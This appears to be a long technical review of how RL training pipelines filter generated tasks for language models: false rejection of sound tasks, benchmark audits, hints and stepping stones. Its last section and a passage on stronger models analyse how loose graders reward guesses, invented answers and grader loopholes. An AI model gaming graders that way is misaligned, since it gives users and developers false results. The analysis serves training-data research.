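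The filter in *Absolute Zero* stores every puzzle whose program runs, uses no forbidden packages and returns the same output twice, even if the solver never gets the puzzle right. The proposer's reward caps difficulty instead. It is zero if the solver's attempts all fail or all succeed, and otherwise one minus the observed success rate.

A single success in many attempts therefore earns the most, but a proposer that aims for very low pass rates usually gets nothing. With *n* independent attempts at a puzzle of true pass rate *p*, its expected reward is

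(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With eight attempts, the expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the pass rate is about 26%, and is only 0.07 at a pass rate of 1%. The training update compares each reward with the average for proposals of the same type, so a reward of zero makes similar proposals less likely. Puzzles far beyond the solver's ability can still enter the collection, but the proposer learns to write fewer of them.

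### PROPEL: predicting the pass rate

Rewarding a builder this way requires several solver attempts for every proposed task, and in software repair one attempt can take tens of minutes. Wolf and colleagues developed PROPEL to avoid this delay. They run the real solver once on a large pool of generated tasks and use the results to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a frozen copy of the builder as it processes a task. During the builder's training, the probe's score is the reward for valid tasks, and invalid tasks receive a fixed penalty.

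For mathematics and coding puzzles, the probe learns to recognise tasks that the solver gets right in one, two or three of eight attempts. For software bugs, the target is one or two successes in three attempts. A task that the solver never gets right counts as a negative example, like one that it always gets right.

Rejecting a task that the solver never solves is sometimes the right treatment. In one coding puzzle from the untrained builder, the solver had to reconstruct a function that converts numbers to binary, given a description and five examples. According to the description, an input of 0 should return a list containing a single zero. The function returns an empty list instead, so a solver that follows the description fails, and the puzzle scored zero out of eight. Running the code had ensured that the stored answer matched the code, but not that it matched the description.

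Wolf and colleagues mainly report the share of generated tasks that fall in the target range, measured with the real solver. For coding puzzles, this share rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a three-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a seven-billion-parameter one. When the builder was trained on live attempts by the smaller solver, the share reached only 14.0%, and the training used 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 for the probe. The puzzles also became less varied. For the smaller solver, the share on the most common topic grew from about a third to about three quarters, and in the trained builder's output that topic was sorting. These results do not show that a learner trained on the tasks would improve.

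For software bugs in repositories the builder had not seen in training, the share in the target range rose from 9.8% (6 of 61) before training to 19.6% (29 of 148) after it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the counts are small and there was only one training run.

The share of bugs that the solver never repaired rose even more, from 18.0% to 60.8%, although the reward was meant to discourage them. In the repositories used for training, it rose from 16.8% to 54.9%. The probe was probably too inaccurate to tell very hard bugs from suitable ones, since its balanced accuracy was 0.59 and guessing would give 0.5. PROPEL thus moved the builder away from easy bugs but did not stop it from making bugs too hard for the solver. A filter that required one success would discard 90 of those 148 bugs, even though undoing the builder's edit would make the failing tests pass in every case.

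## How many of the discarded tasks were sound?

The most direct way to measure how many sound tasks a filter discards is to run it on tasks already known to be sound, since every rejection is then a mistake. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this in *FLAMES* with 500 mathematics problems, and the filter rejected 30% of them. They ran the test because a model trained on filtered problems had done slightly worse than one trained on the unfiltered set.

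### A filter tried on sound problems

The problems come from MATH, a public collection of human-written competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. The filter comes from an earlier project on machine-written problems. It prompts the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to act as a mathematics teacher and judge whether the text is a mathematics problem and whether the stated conditions are enough to solve it. The model reasons step by step, then answers yes or no.

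| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 66 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 30% |

Levels 4 and 5 make up 52% of the problems but 70% of the rejections. The share of level 5 problems falls from 27% before filtering to 19% after it, so the filter makes the collection easier.

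This result concerns a model's judgment of whether a problem is solvable, not its success over repeated attempts. The prompt suggests trying the problem first, but the filter never compares an answer with the stored one, so the model can reject problems it would have solved or accept problems it could not. It seems to reject problems it would have solved quite often. The same model answers 83.6% of MATH problems correctly, so requiring one correct answer in a single attempt would reject only about 16% of them, roughly half as many as the yes-or-no judgment. However, MATH is old and public, and the model may have seen some of the problems in training. A filter that required a correct answer would probably reject more problems if they were new to the model.

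Seegmiller and colleagues also ran the filter on 150,000 machine-written problems, and it kept about 70,000. The MATH figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the other 80,000 were sound. On MATH as a whole, the filter rejected 151 sound problems for every 349 it kept. If the same ratio held here and all 70,000 kept problems were sound, about 30,000 of the discarded problems were sound, or 38%. At the level 5 ratio of 66 rejected for every 68 kept, the number would be about 68,000, or 85%. The higher ratio is plausible because the machine-written problems came from a procedure that makes existing problems more complex. Some of the 70,000 were probably broken, however, which would lower both estimates.

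### Evidence that unsolved tasks are often broken

In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had one model write new mathematics problems with solutions by altering existing ones, and had a smaller model attempt each problem 16 times. A much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answered 1,000 of the problems. They counted a problem as valid if Gemini's answer matched the stored one, and found that problems on which the smaller model had lower pass rates were much less likely to be valid.

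Some of that decline may come from Gemini's own mistakes. If Gemini gets a sound problem wrong, its answer won't match the stored one, and the problem counts as invalid. Suppose the stored answer is correct for 60% of problems at every pass rate, and Gemini never reproduces an incorrect one. If Gemini solves 98% of the easy problems and 70% of the hard ones, measured validity falls from 59% to 42% while true validity stays at 60%. In practice, true validity probably falls too, because solvers rarely match a wrong stored answer, so problems with wrong answers tend to have low pass rates. The comparison with Gemini doesn't show how much of the decline comes from each effect.

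Two of the paper's examples show that little can be inferred about a single problem from its low pass rate. The first problem is to find the smallest base in which the number 1000 needs exactly four digits. The stored answer, 6, is right, and 4 of the 16 attempts reached it. The second is to find a quadratic with real coefficients, a root at −2*i* and a constant term of 5. The stored answer is *x*² + 9, which does not have that root, yet 2 of the 16 attempts gave it. The question is sound, since (5/4)*x*² + 5 is a correct answer, but the answer key is wrong. A rule requiring at least one success in 16 would keep both problems.

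*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) removes training problems that a strong model keeps failing, also on the grounds that the failures often come from incorrect stored answers.

The most thorough human review of often-failed tasks is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bugs from real Python projects, and three software engineers had reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. When an engineer reported a fault, another team checked it. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

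In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required one particular implementation and so rejected other correct ones. One test, for example, imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a fix for three related bugs, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

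This figure does not directly describe a discarded pool, because the tasks that o3 did not solve consistently include some that it solved in part of its runs, and a filter that required one success in 64 would have kept those. OpenAI does not state how many of the 138 tasks o3 never solved. It also does not report a similar audit of the other 362 tasks, so the audit does not show how much more common faults are among tasks that models often fail.

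In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier found fewer faults in the same benchmark. Of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, they checked 40 by hand for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid, using deliberately strict criteria to get an upper estimate.

About 65% of the unsolved tasks looked sound in one audit, and about 41% of the often-failed tasks did in the other. The way the tasks were chosen probably does not explain the gap, because tasks that nobody has solved should, if anything, contain more faults than tasks that one model solves unreliably. The audit with the lower figure used six engineers and a second check, so it may have found faults that the lighter review missed. Brand and Denain concluded that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty,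 but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted 125 unsolved terminal tasks and found no disqualifying fault in 78 of them (62%). Also requiring at least two runs of the reference solution would leave only 25 (20%), because the other 53 lack enough runs.

Even the 78 may include tasks with overly narrow tests. Every SWE-bench task comes with the original human fix, which passes the tests, yet OpenAI's reviewers found faults in 82 of the tasks. A passing reference solution shows that the grader accepts one correct solution, but the grader might reject all others.

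Sound tasks can have lower pass rates than faulty ones. *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws* (Crawford, 2026) describes how Snorkel AI, which sells training data, sorts terminal tasks. The company accepts tasks that are achievable for an agent, require substantive work, and have correct logic and a reliable environment. In runs with several models, the accepted tasks had lower pass rates than the rejected ones. Part of this difference arises because the substantive-work requirement removes easy tasks. But the difference also means that a low pass rate is poor evidence of a fault when reviewers have already removed many of the broken tasks.

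People wrote most of the tasks in these benchmark audits and had reviewed many of them beforehand. Pipelines that generate tasks start with worse material. On the websites of Zhang and colleagues, fewer than half of the tasks were feasible before repair. Some faults in generated tasks make failure certain, such as a test that imports part of a software library that later versions removed, or one that depends on a setup file missing from the container. A pipeline can find many of these faults by applying simple rules to the task's files. If it removes these faults before the solver starts, a larger share of the tasks that the solver fails will be sound.

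### The discard rate does not reveal the false-rejection rate

Two filters can discard the same share of tasks but lose very different numbers of sound ones. Suppose a filter keeps a task only if the solver succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and the pool contains three kinds of task. The solver passes easy sound tasks 50% of the time, hard sound tasks 2% of the time, and broken tasks never. On average, the filter discards almost none of the easy tasks, 72.4% of the hard ones (0.98^16), and all of the broken ones.

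If *h* is the share of hard sound tasks in the pool and *b* the share of broken ones, Bayes' rule gives

sound share of the discarded pool = 0.724*h* / (0.724*h* + *b*)

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sound tasks | 40% | 45% |
| Hard sound tasks | 20% | 2% |
| Broken tasks | 40% | 53% |
| **Share of the pool that the filter discards** | **54%** | **54%** |
| **Sound share of the discarded tasks** | **27%** | **3%** |
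| Share of the pool with exactly one success | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Share of the discarded tasks that would pass in another 16 attempts | 7.3% | 0.7% |

The filter discards 54% of each pool, close to the half that Gandhi and colleagues report. If each pool had about 6,500 candidates, as theirs did, the filter would discard roughly 940 sound tasks from pool A and 94 from pool B. The discard rate alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

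The last two rows do distinguish the pools, and a developer can measure both without human review. If many sound tasks have very low pass rates, the solver will solve some of them exactly once by luck. A large number of tasks solved only once therefore suggests that the solver failed many similar tasks on every attempt. Running the solver again on the discarded tasks tests this directly.

Both signals miss sound tasks that the solver almost never passes. If it passed the hard tasks in pool A only once in 10,000 attempts, the filter would discard nearly all of them, but almost none would show a single success or pass on a second try. The solver can also pass a broken task once by luck, as it nearly did with the quadratic whose stored answer was wrong, and each such pass inflates the estimated loss.

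### Retesting with a stronger model

A stronger solver can pass some tasks that the original solver would almost never pass. Most results from retesting tasks with a stronger solver come from pipelines that use two models of different strength to select tasks, not from studies designed to measure false rejections.

*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for problems a small model cannot answer. Qwen3-8B tried each problem four times without extended reasoning, and the pipeline kept the 815,300 it got wrong every time. A stronger reasoning model then tried each of these five times, and the developers kept 459,600 as solvable. An ordinary solve filter using Qwen3-8B would have discarded all 815,300, although a stronger model could answer at least 56% of them. The other 44% could have wrong answer keys, be ambiguous, or be too hard for the stronger model as well.

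The results are similar for machine-written tasks in which an agent operates a computer. *SCALECUA* (2026) compares two models on two types of task, with 150 tasks of each type. A weak model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Base, passed 12.6% of the first type and 14.0% of the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.6% and 50.0%. If each model attempted each task once, Claude passed at least 46% of the tasks that the weak model failed in the first type, and at least 42% in the second. These minimums assume that Claude also passed every task the weak model passed.

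Both comparisons start from a weak solver, so they show how many valid tasks a filter can lose when it relies on one. They are weaker evidence about a filter that uses o3 or another strong model, because it would already have kept most of the tasks that Claude recovered. A larger share of the tasks it discards should be broken.

Mistral AI changed its filtering because it expected losses of this kind. *Magistral* (2025), its report on training a reasoning model, describes two rounds of filtering. In the first, the developers used Mistral Large 2, the weaker model, to select problems. In the second, they had a stronger model, trained by reinforcement learning, attempt every problem in the original dataset 16 times, including those the first round had removed. They argue that with the weaker model alone, they would have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable.

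*Magistral* also describes a way to sort some of the failures. When most of the model's 16 answers agreed with each other but not with the stored answer, the developers removed the problem as probably wrong. A problem that gets 16 different wrong answers may just be hard, whereas the stored answer is more likely to be wrong if the model keeps giving the same different answer. This method still removes a sound problem if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

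Other developers do not make this second check, at least for terminal tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its developers discarded tasks a strong model failed to solve within *k* attempts.

A discarded task may be broken even if a later model passes it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that was not specified in the task description. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Such recall is less likely with newly generated tasks, since no model has seen them before, but a stronger model may be better at finding loopholes in a grader. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the successful attempts before counting the tasks as sound.

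### Seeded tasks and blind audits

A seeding test measures false rejections without sorting the discarded tasks into sound and unsound. A developer mixes tasks known to be sound into the candidates, runs the filter and counts how many of the known-sound tasks it discards. The MATH experiment works this way, except that its filter assesses whether problems are solvable, and the seeded problems differ from the machine-written ones it normally screens.

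Suitable seeds are hard to find. They have to be new to the solver and as hard as the tasks the developer worries about losing, since the rejection rate on MATH more than tripled from the easiest level to the hardest. Human-written tasks that a second person has solved would work. So would generated tasks with a known solution, such as the planted bugs of Wolf and colleagues, provided someone has checked that the instruction is complete. There also have to be enough seeds, since even with 134 problems at level 5, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 41% to 58%.

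In an audit, the developer draws a random sample of the discarded tasks, mixes it with tasks that the filter kept, and gives both to reviewers without showing them the filter's decision or the solver's record. A reviewer who knows that every model has failed a task will probably look harder for a fault. The kept tasks show how often reviewers find faults in tasks that a model can solve. Neither SWE-bench audit included such a comparison group.

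A small sample is enough to distinguish pools as different as the two above. Among 50 discarded tasks, reviewers should find about 13 sound ones in pool A and one or two in pool B. Even if reviewing a task cost as much as buying one, which Barber and Denain heard was $200 to $2,000, reviewing all 50 would cost $10,000 to $100,000. That is a lot for a small research group but probably not for a company that trains frontier models.

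No developer appears to have published a blind audit of the tasks it discarded, or a seeding test of a solve filter on machine-written tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* comes fairly close. Its developers used expert annotators to measure how well their automated quality checks worked and to find cases where a check's result did not match its purpose. The same annotators could have reviewed a sample of the tasks that the strong model failed.

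Using models as reviewers would be cheaper but less reliable. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues compared an automatic panel of judges with human labels on 53 contested attempts. The panel was unanimous on 48 of them, but its majority verdict matched the human label on only 41.

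## What does a learner lose when hard tasks are discarded?

A false rejection matters only if the learner could have gained from the discarded task. The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the tasks a filter removes. Seegmiller and colleagues did this with six filtering rules, in the same project where they tested a solvability filter on MATH.

### Training with and without the filtered problems

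They had one model generate 150,000 mathematics problems and another write three solutions to each. For each rule, they trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on the problems it kept, using supervised fine-tuning, in which the learner imitates written solutions instead of making its own attempts. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

| Rule | Problems kept | GSM8K | MATH | Average | Average with every set cut to 45,000 |
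|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 82.9 | 56.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Judged solvable, best-rated solution | 70,000 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 84.1 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Keep all, first solution | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Keep all, majority solution if there is one, otherwise the first | 150,000 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

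The two rules that kept every problem beat the strictest rule by 3.3 and 4.0 points. When every set was cut to 45,000 problems, the averages ranged from 69.1 to 69.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

The last rule adds 60,000 problems, on which all three answers differed, to those kept by the rule requiring at least two matching answers. At most one of three different answers can be right, so the first solution to these problems should be right no more than a third of the time. Adding them still raised the average from 72.0 to 73.7.

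Keeping more problems helped, even though many had wrong solutions. But the experiment does not show how much the hard ones contributed, since 60,000 more ordinary problems might have helped as much. When the sets were the same size, the less strictly filtered ones did no better, although they probably contained more hard problems. They also contained more wrong solutions, which could have cancelled any benefit from the hard problems.

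The result also may not hold for reinforcement learning. A learner can imitate a written solution even to a problem it could never solve, but in reinforcement learning it gets no training signal from a problem it always fails.

Filtering can help considerably in reinforcement learning. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 78,000 mathematics problems, which raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2 to 62.3. When they trained it only on problems that it solved some of the time, with at least one correct answer finished within the length limit, the average rose to 67.0.

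Most of this benefit probably came from removing easy problems. With answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the model solved about 81% of the pool in all eight attempts and failed only 6.3% in all eight. Some of the gain seems to come from finishing sooner. Training and the main evaluation both limited answers to 16,000 tokens. When Lu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens in the evaluation, the model scored 75.9 before training and 72.0 after training on the filtered problems.

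### Why the loss may be small

Tasks that the learner always fails use compute without teaching it anything. *POPE* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts at more than half of the problems in a widely used training set. A developer who keeps all of these problems spends compute on thousands of failed attempts.

When the screening solver is much stronger than the learner, the tasks it never solves are usually too hard for the learner too, so the learner loses little when they are discarded. The loss matters when developers reuse the same task collection to train a stronger successor.

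Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to teach a model to solve few problems that it couldn't solve before. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, trained small models on MATH and sampled 64 answers per problem before and after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model they examine most closely, training made two problems newly solvable in part of the training set and none in the test set. They call this limit a "coverage wall".

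One explanation rests on the difference between choosing a method and executing it. Even the smallest model usually chose a valid method but often made mistakes in carrying it out. Training mainly reduced those mistakes, which helps on problems the model already solves sometimes but is not enough when it has no workable method.

Qin and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a model must work out a sequence of actions from indirect clues and then apply it. In that task, reinforcement learning did make new problems solvable. The gain was larger when they removed misleading context, allowed fewer possible actions, or supplied four times as much reinforcement learning data. So the limit on what reinforcement learning can teach may partly reflect too little or too narrow training data, and filtering could reduce or narrow that data further. Qin and colleagues studied only small models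 and caution that larger ones might behave differently.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, also finds little expansion in a broader comparison of 20 released models with the models they were trained from, on physics and mathematics. He counts a problem as out of the starting model's reach if that model finishes eight answers and all are wrong. He scores the trained model on those problems, then subtracts the starting model's score on the problems that the trained model never solves, to correct for problems that one model solves by luck. The net gain is at most 2.1 percentage points on any of his four test sets.

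Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, and just 3.5% remained valid cases after he sampled more answers or read the solutions. Physics made up at most about 1% of the training data in nearly all the recipes that state their mix, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of training directly on hard physics problems. The small gain in mathematics is more relevant because every recipe included mathematics in its training data.

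A learner may also learn the skills for hard tasks by practising easier ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* shows this with a graph search puzzle. The model never earned a reward when trained only on graphs with ten paths of ten nodes, but adding an equal number of graphs with five paths of five nodes eventually enabled it to solve the larger ones.

Some kinds of easy graph did not help. With graphs of two paths, the model learned to try only two branches before answering. With five paths of two nodes, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. But mixing these two kinds with the five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs worked, so the developers did not need to know in advance which kind would be useful.

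The same study comes close to a controlled test of discarding tasks. A model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs, and one trained on an equal mix of both solved about 85%. Dropping the ten-by-ten graphs, which the model initially never solved, therefore lowered accuracy on them by about 20 percentage points, but most of the skill still transferred from the smaller graphs. The researchers trained both models as helpers for another method, not to make this comparison. The comparison also uses a single small model and a puzzle where one procedure works at every size.

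Mathematics problems do not share a single procedure in this way, and mixing easy and hard ones can fail. *POPE* reports that training on both together mainly sped up progress on the easy problems and often stalled or reversed it on the hard ones.

Supervised fine-tuning provides some evidence of transfer in mathematics. Seegmiller and colleagues generated problems from GSM8K and MATH, trained models on them, and tested those models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The model scored 5.3% before fine-tuning and between 19.9% and 25.2% after it, depending on how the problems were generated. The highest score came from a method that makes existing problems more complex, so harder practice may transfer better. However, the learner was trained to copy a stronger model's solutions, which may account for some of the gain.

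### Tasks that become learnable later

A task the learner always fails at the start of training may give a signal later, as the learner improves. In *Endless Terminals*, one learner improved from 10.7% to 53.3%, a gain of about 2.3 units on the logistic scale. The same gain would raise the pass rate on a much harder task from 1% to about 9%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 8% to 52%. But a filter that required at least one success in 16 attempts by the untrained learner would have discarded that task 85% of the time.

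How much the learner loses depends on whether the filter is permanent. *DAPO* drops a question only from the current batch, so it can return when the learner has improved. Foster and Foerster retest candidate questions at intervals and train mostly on those the learner sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On MATH, their method first picked questions with short solutions, then gradually moved to questions with longer ones. Test accuracy rose faster than with random selection. A filter applied once, before training, would keep only the questions that were suitable at the start.

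In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, including 147 that it had previously failed in all of 64 attempts. Over 1,200 training steps, they repeatedly gave it eight new attempts at each of the 147. The share it solved at least once rose to about 24% within the first 400 steps and then levelled off. The rest were still using compute at the end of training.

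The model may not have needed to train on those 147 problems to make this progress. The same run raised its accuracy from 0.6% to 23.9% on 22 held-out problems, which it had also failed 64 times. Training on other problems must therefore have helped.

A model can learn to solve a hard problem during training and later lose that ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model failed in all of 256 attempts. Standard training made some of them solvable by the second pass through the data, but by the twentieth the model could no longer solve some of those. Measuring a model only at the end of training can therefore miss earlier progress on hard problems.

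Some tasks look unsolvable only because the model has had too few attempts. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times and gave the untrained model eight more attempts at each. It solved 9.5% of them at least once. After training on new problems derived from these, it solved 25.0%.

Training can also help a learner solve tasks that it failed even with assistance. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), a stronger model corrects individual steps as a small agent works. The researchers kept some tasks that the agent still failed after several corrections and used them for reinforcement learning. The agent later solved some of these tasks. The researchers read 50 such cases and attributed only 12% to unstable output, such as a badly formatted command that the agent happened to get right the second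 time. In one of the other cases, the agent had learned to check its answer before submitting it.

### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can also make a hard task learnable immediately by adding a hint during training and removing it later. In an example from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner must add up all bases *b* greater than 9 for which 17 divides 97 when both are written in base *b*. This means *b* + 7 must divide 9*b* + 7, which equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56. So *b* + 7 must divide 56, which makes *b* 21 or 49 and the answer 70. A hint could suggest rewriting 9*b* + 7 in terms of *b* + 7 without revealing the answer. If the hint makes some attempts succeed, the learner gets a signal from a problem that otherwise gave none.

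To measure the effect of such help, Zhu and Han had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions to the 147 unsolved problems. They then showed the untrained learner different fractions of each solution.

| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Their training method gradually withdraws the help. Each problem has a limit on how many solution steps the learner can see, which starts at the full solution. On each visit, the program shows a random number of steps between zero and that limit. If at least half of the attempts succeed, that number becomes the new limit, so the limit never rises. For a nine-step solution, one visit in ten is unaided at first, rising to one in four once the limit falls to three.

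They trained on 128 of the problems this way and compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning on all 2,000, using the same number of training steps. The average over nine benchmarks was 47.3 for the 128 hard problems and 44.3 for the full set. On the 22 held-out unsolved problems, the 128 scored 31.8% and the full set 23.9%. The full set did slightly better on a general sample from the same source as the training problems, with 68.6% to 68.2%.

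So hard problems can be very useful with the right help, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their difficulty. The hints contained knowledge from a much stronger model, which the ordinary run never received, and the main comparison has no run with hints on easier problems. The method also needs a correct solution to each problem, so Zhu and Han dropped the 11 of the 147 problems that DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't solve.

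Without hints, the number of attempts needed to learn from hard tasks can be impractically large. *QuestA* (2025), which adds part of the solution to the prompt, proves that if the learner's chance of producing a correct solution is below some small value δ on every question, about 1/δ total attempts leave a fixed chance that training never updates the model. For example, at a success rate of one in a million, there is about a 37% chance that a million attempts all fail and the model learns nothing.

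The learner may need a different amount of help on each problem. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model adjusts the hints during training. When the teacher raised the hint ratio from 25 to 45 or 50, the learner succeeded at least once the next time on about 55 to 60% of the problems it had always failed. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that a model's own hints also help on problems with a pass rate of zero, though a teacher's hints help more.

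A learner that succeeds with hints can still fail without them. *AutoScaffold* therefore regularly tests its learner without hints on 200 held-out problems. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints from the question, one of the learner's wrong attempts and the reference solution. That model earns more reward for hints that are likely to also improve the learner's attempts without hints.

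Yang finds less transfer than these methods aim for. Two of the 20 models he examined had been trained with hints or similar help, one of them with *QuestA*. Their net gain on problems the starting model couldn't solve was at most 1.8 points. He also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on hard physics problems and supplied the physical setup in five different ways. The experiment did not show that this help improved results on held-out problems more than plain reinforcement learning did. Once the model found a correct answer to a problem, it learned to solve that problem more often, but not others. This was a small training run, so it doesn't rule out transfer at a larger scale.

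The experiments with hints mostly use mathematics, but hints could also work for machine-built terminal tasks, because many already have a reference solution. For the log task, a hint might explain how to compute the checksum. Using hints makes it more important that the reference solution is right, because if it reports 37 corrupted entries and the log holds 41, the hints will steer the learner towards the wrong count.

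### Building easier tasks from unsolved ones

A developer can also leave a hard task out of training and use it to create easier ones. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) studies stepping stones, which are simpler questions that help a model with a harder one. The researchers read the most helpful stepping stone for each of 100 competition problems. Some used smaller numbers or a special case, some asked for a general formula, and others covered an intermediate result or practised the main technique in a different setting. For the log task, a stepping stone might be a log with only three entries or a separate exercise on computing one checksum.

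The way a model writes tasks can also produce stepping stones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model revises a coding problem over several turns, producing easier and harder versions. A pipeline that saves only the last version discards the others, which a learner could use to practice for it.

*MagicBeanStalk* begins by testing whether unsolved problems show which skills a model lacks. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt, even though it had finished every answer within the length limit. For each problem, they used a verified solution from a stronger model to write one simpler problem that needed some of the same steps. They then put the simpler problem and its solution in the prompt and asked gpt-oss-120b to solve the original.

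The model now solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its mean accuracy on the originals rose from 0% to 46.9%. The model was not trained during this test, so the gain came entirely from the worked example. Another model checked that the example did not give away the original solution. The result suggests that the model could do much of what these problems required but did not find the right approach without help.

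The full method turns such problems into training data. Stronger models solve each original problem, called a seed, and split it into two or three easier parts. They keep the split only if a weaker model does better on the seed when given the solved parts, and they may split the parts again. They then write harder variants of the smallest parts and combine these into a new problem with a structure like the seed's. Finally, gpt-oss-120b attempts each new problem eight times. The pipeline keeps the problem if between one and seven attempts succeed and at least one correct answer fits within the length limit.

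The method produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times. Asking the stronger models directly for variations did so for 43.8%. Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on the eight benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, which is 2.8 points higher than training on the filtered part of the original pool. Training still helped with longer answers, raising the score at 32,000 tokens from 75.9 to 77.4.

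The stronger models that helped write the new problems do not alone explain the difference, because direct variations from the same models reached only 66.8. In a smaller comparison that matched the number of problems, the original seeds gave 65.3 on four benchmarks, direct variations 63.9 and *MagicBeanStalk* 69.2. How the method breaks down and rebuilds problems therefore seems to matter. Whether it needs hard seeds is less clear, because Lu and colleagues did not run the same procedure on easy ones.

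For each seed, one of the stronger models also had to produce a solution that matched the stored answer. The best single model solved only 59 of the 98 test seeds in one attempt, so Lu and colleagues used five models. The full method discards a problem if all of its teachers fail to solve it, so it can recover tasks that were too hard for a weak screening solver but not those that are too hard for the strongest models available.

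## What does it cost to admit broken tasks?

Keeping more unsolved tasks gives the learner more valid ones to practise on, but it also lets in more broken ones. The harm a broken task does depends on which attempts its grader accepts. A task whose grader accepts no attempts wastes compute, while one whose grader accepts wrong answers or shortcuts trains the learner to produce more of them.

### What each fault rewards

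The log task could break in any of these ways. For each fault, the table shows one plausible group of eight attempts and the advantages GRPO would assign. The true count is 41 in the cases where the container holds the log.

| Fault | The eight attempts | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Impossible task**: the log is missing, and the test expects 41 | None can find the count | 0 | (none) | 0 |
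| **Wrong answer key**: the test expects 37 | Three report 41, one reports 37, four report other numbers | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| **Loose grader**: the test checks only that count.txt exists | Three count correctly, three write down a guess, two write no file | 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| **Impossible task with a loose grader**: the log is missing, and the test checks only that count.txt exists | Two invent a number, six report that the log is missing and write no file | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

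The model makes eight attempts at the impossible task and learns nothing from them. If such tasks make up a tenth of the training set, the developer needs about 11% more attempts to get the same number of useful groups, and twice as many if they make up half.

With the wrong answer key, training makes the miscount more likely and the three correct counts less likely, but only if some attempt reports 37. Otherwise all eight scores are 0, and the task has the same effect as an impossible one. A wrong key therefore does the most harm when the learner tends to make the same mistakes as the builder, which is more likely if the two models are closely related.

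The loose grader gives +0.58 to both a careful count and a guess, so the reward doesn't favor counting over guessing, which takes fewer steps. Once every attempt writes a file, all attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing more from the task.

When the task is impossible and the grader is loose, only invented answers earn reward. Training discourages the six attempts that reported the missing log, although a user would want the model to report it.

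A solve filter always discards an impossible task whose grader rejects everything, but it keeps a task with a loose grader if even one attempt passes by a shortcut. The broken tasks that survive are therefore the ones that reward incorrect solutions. The more harmful faults usually occur in tasks with pass rates above zero, although the buyers Barber and Denain interviewed distrusted tasks with a pass rate of zero.

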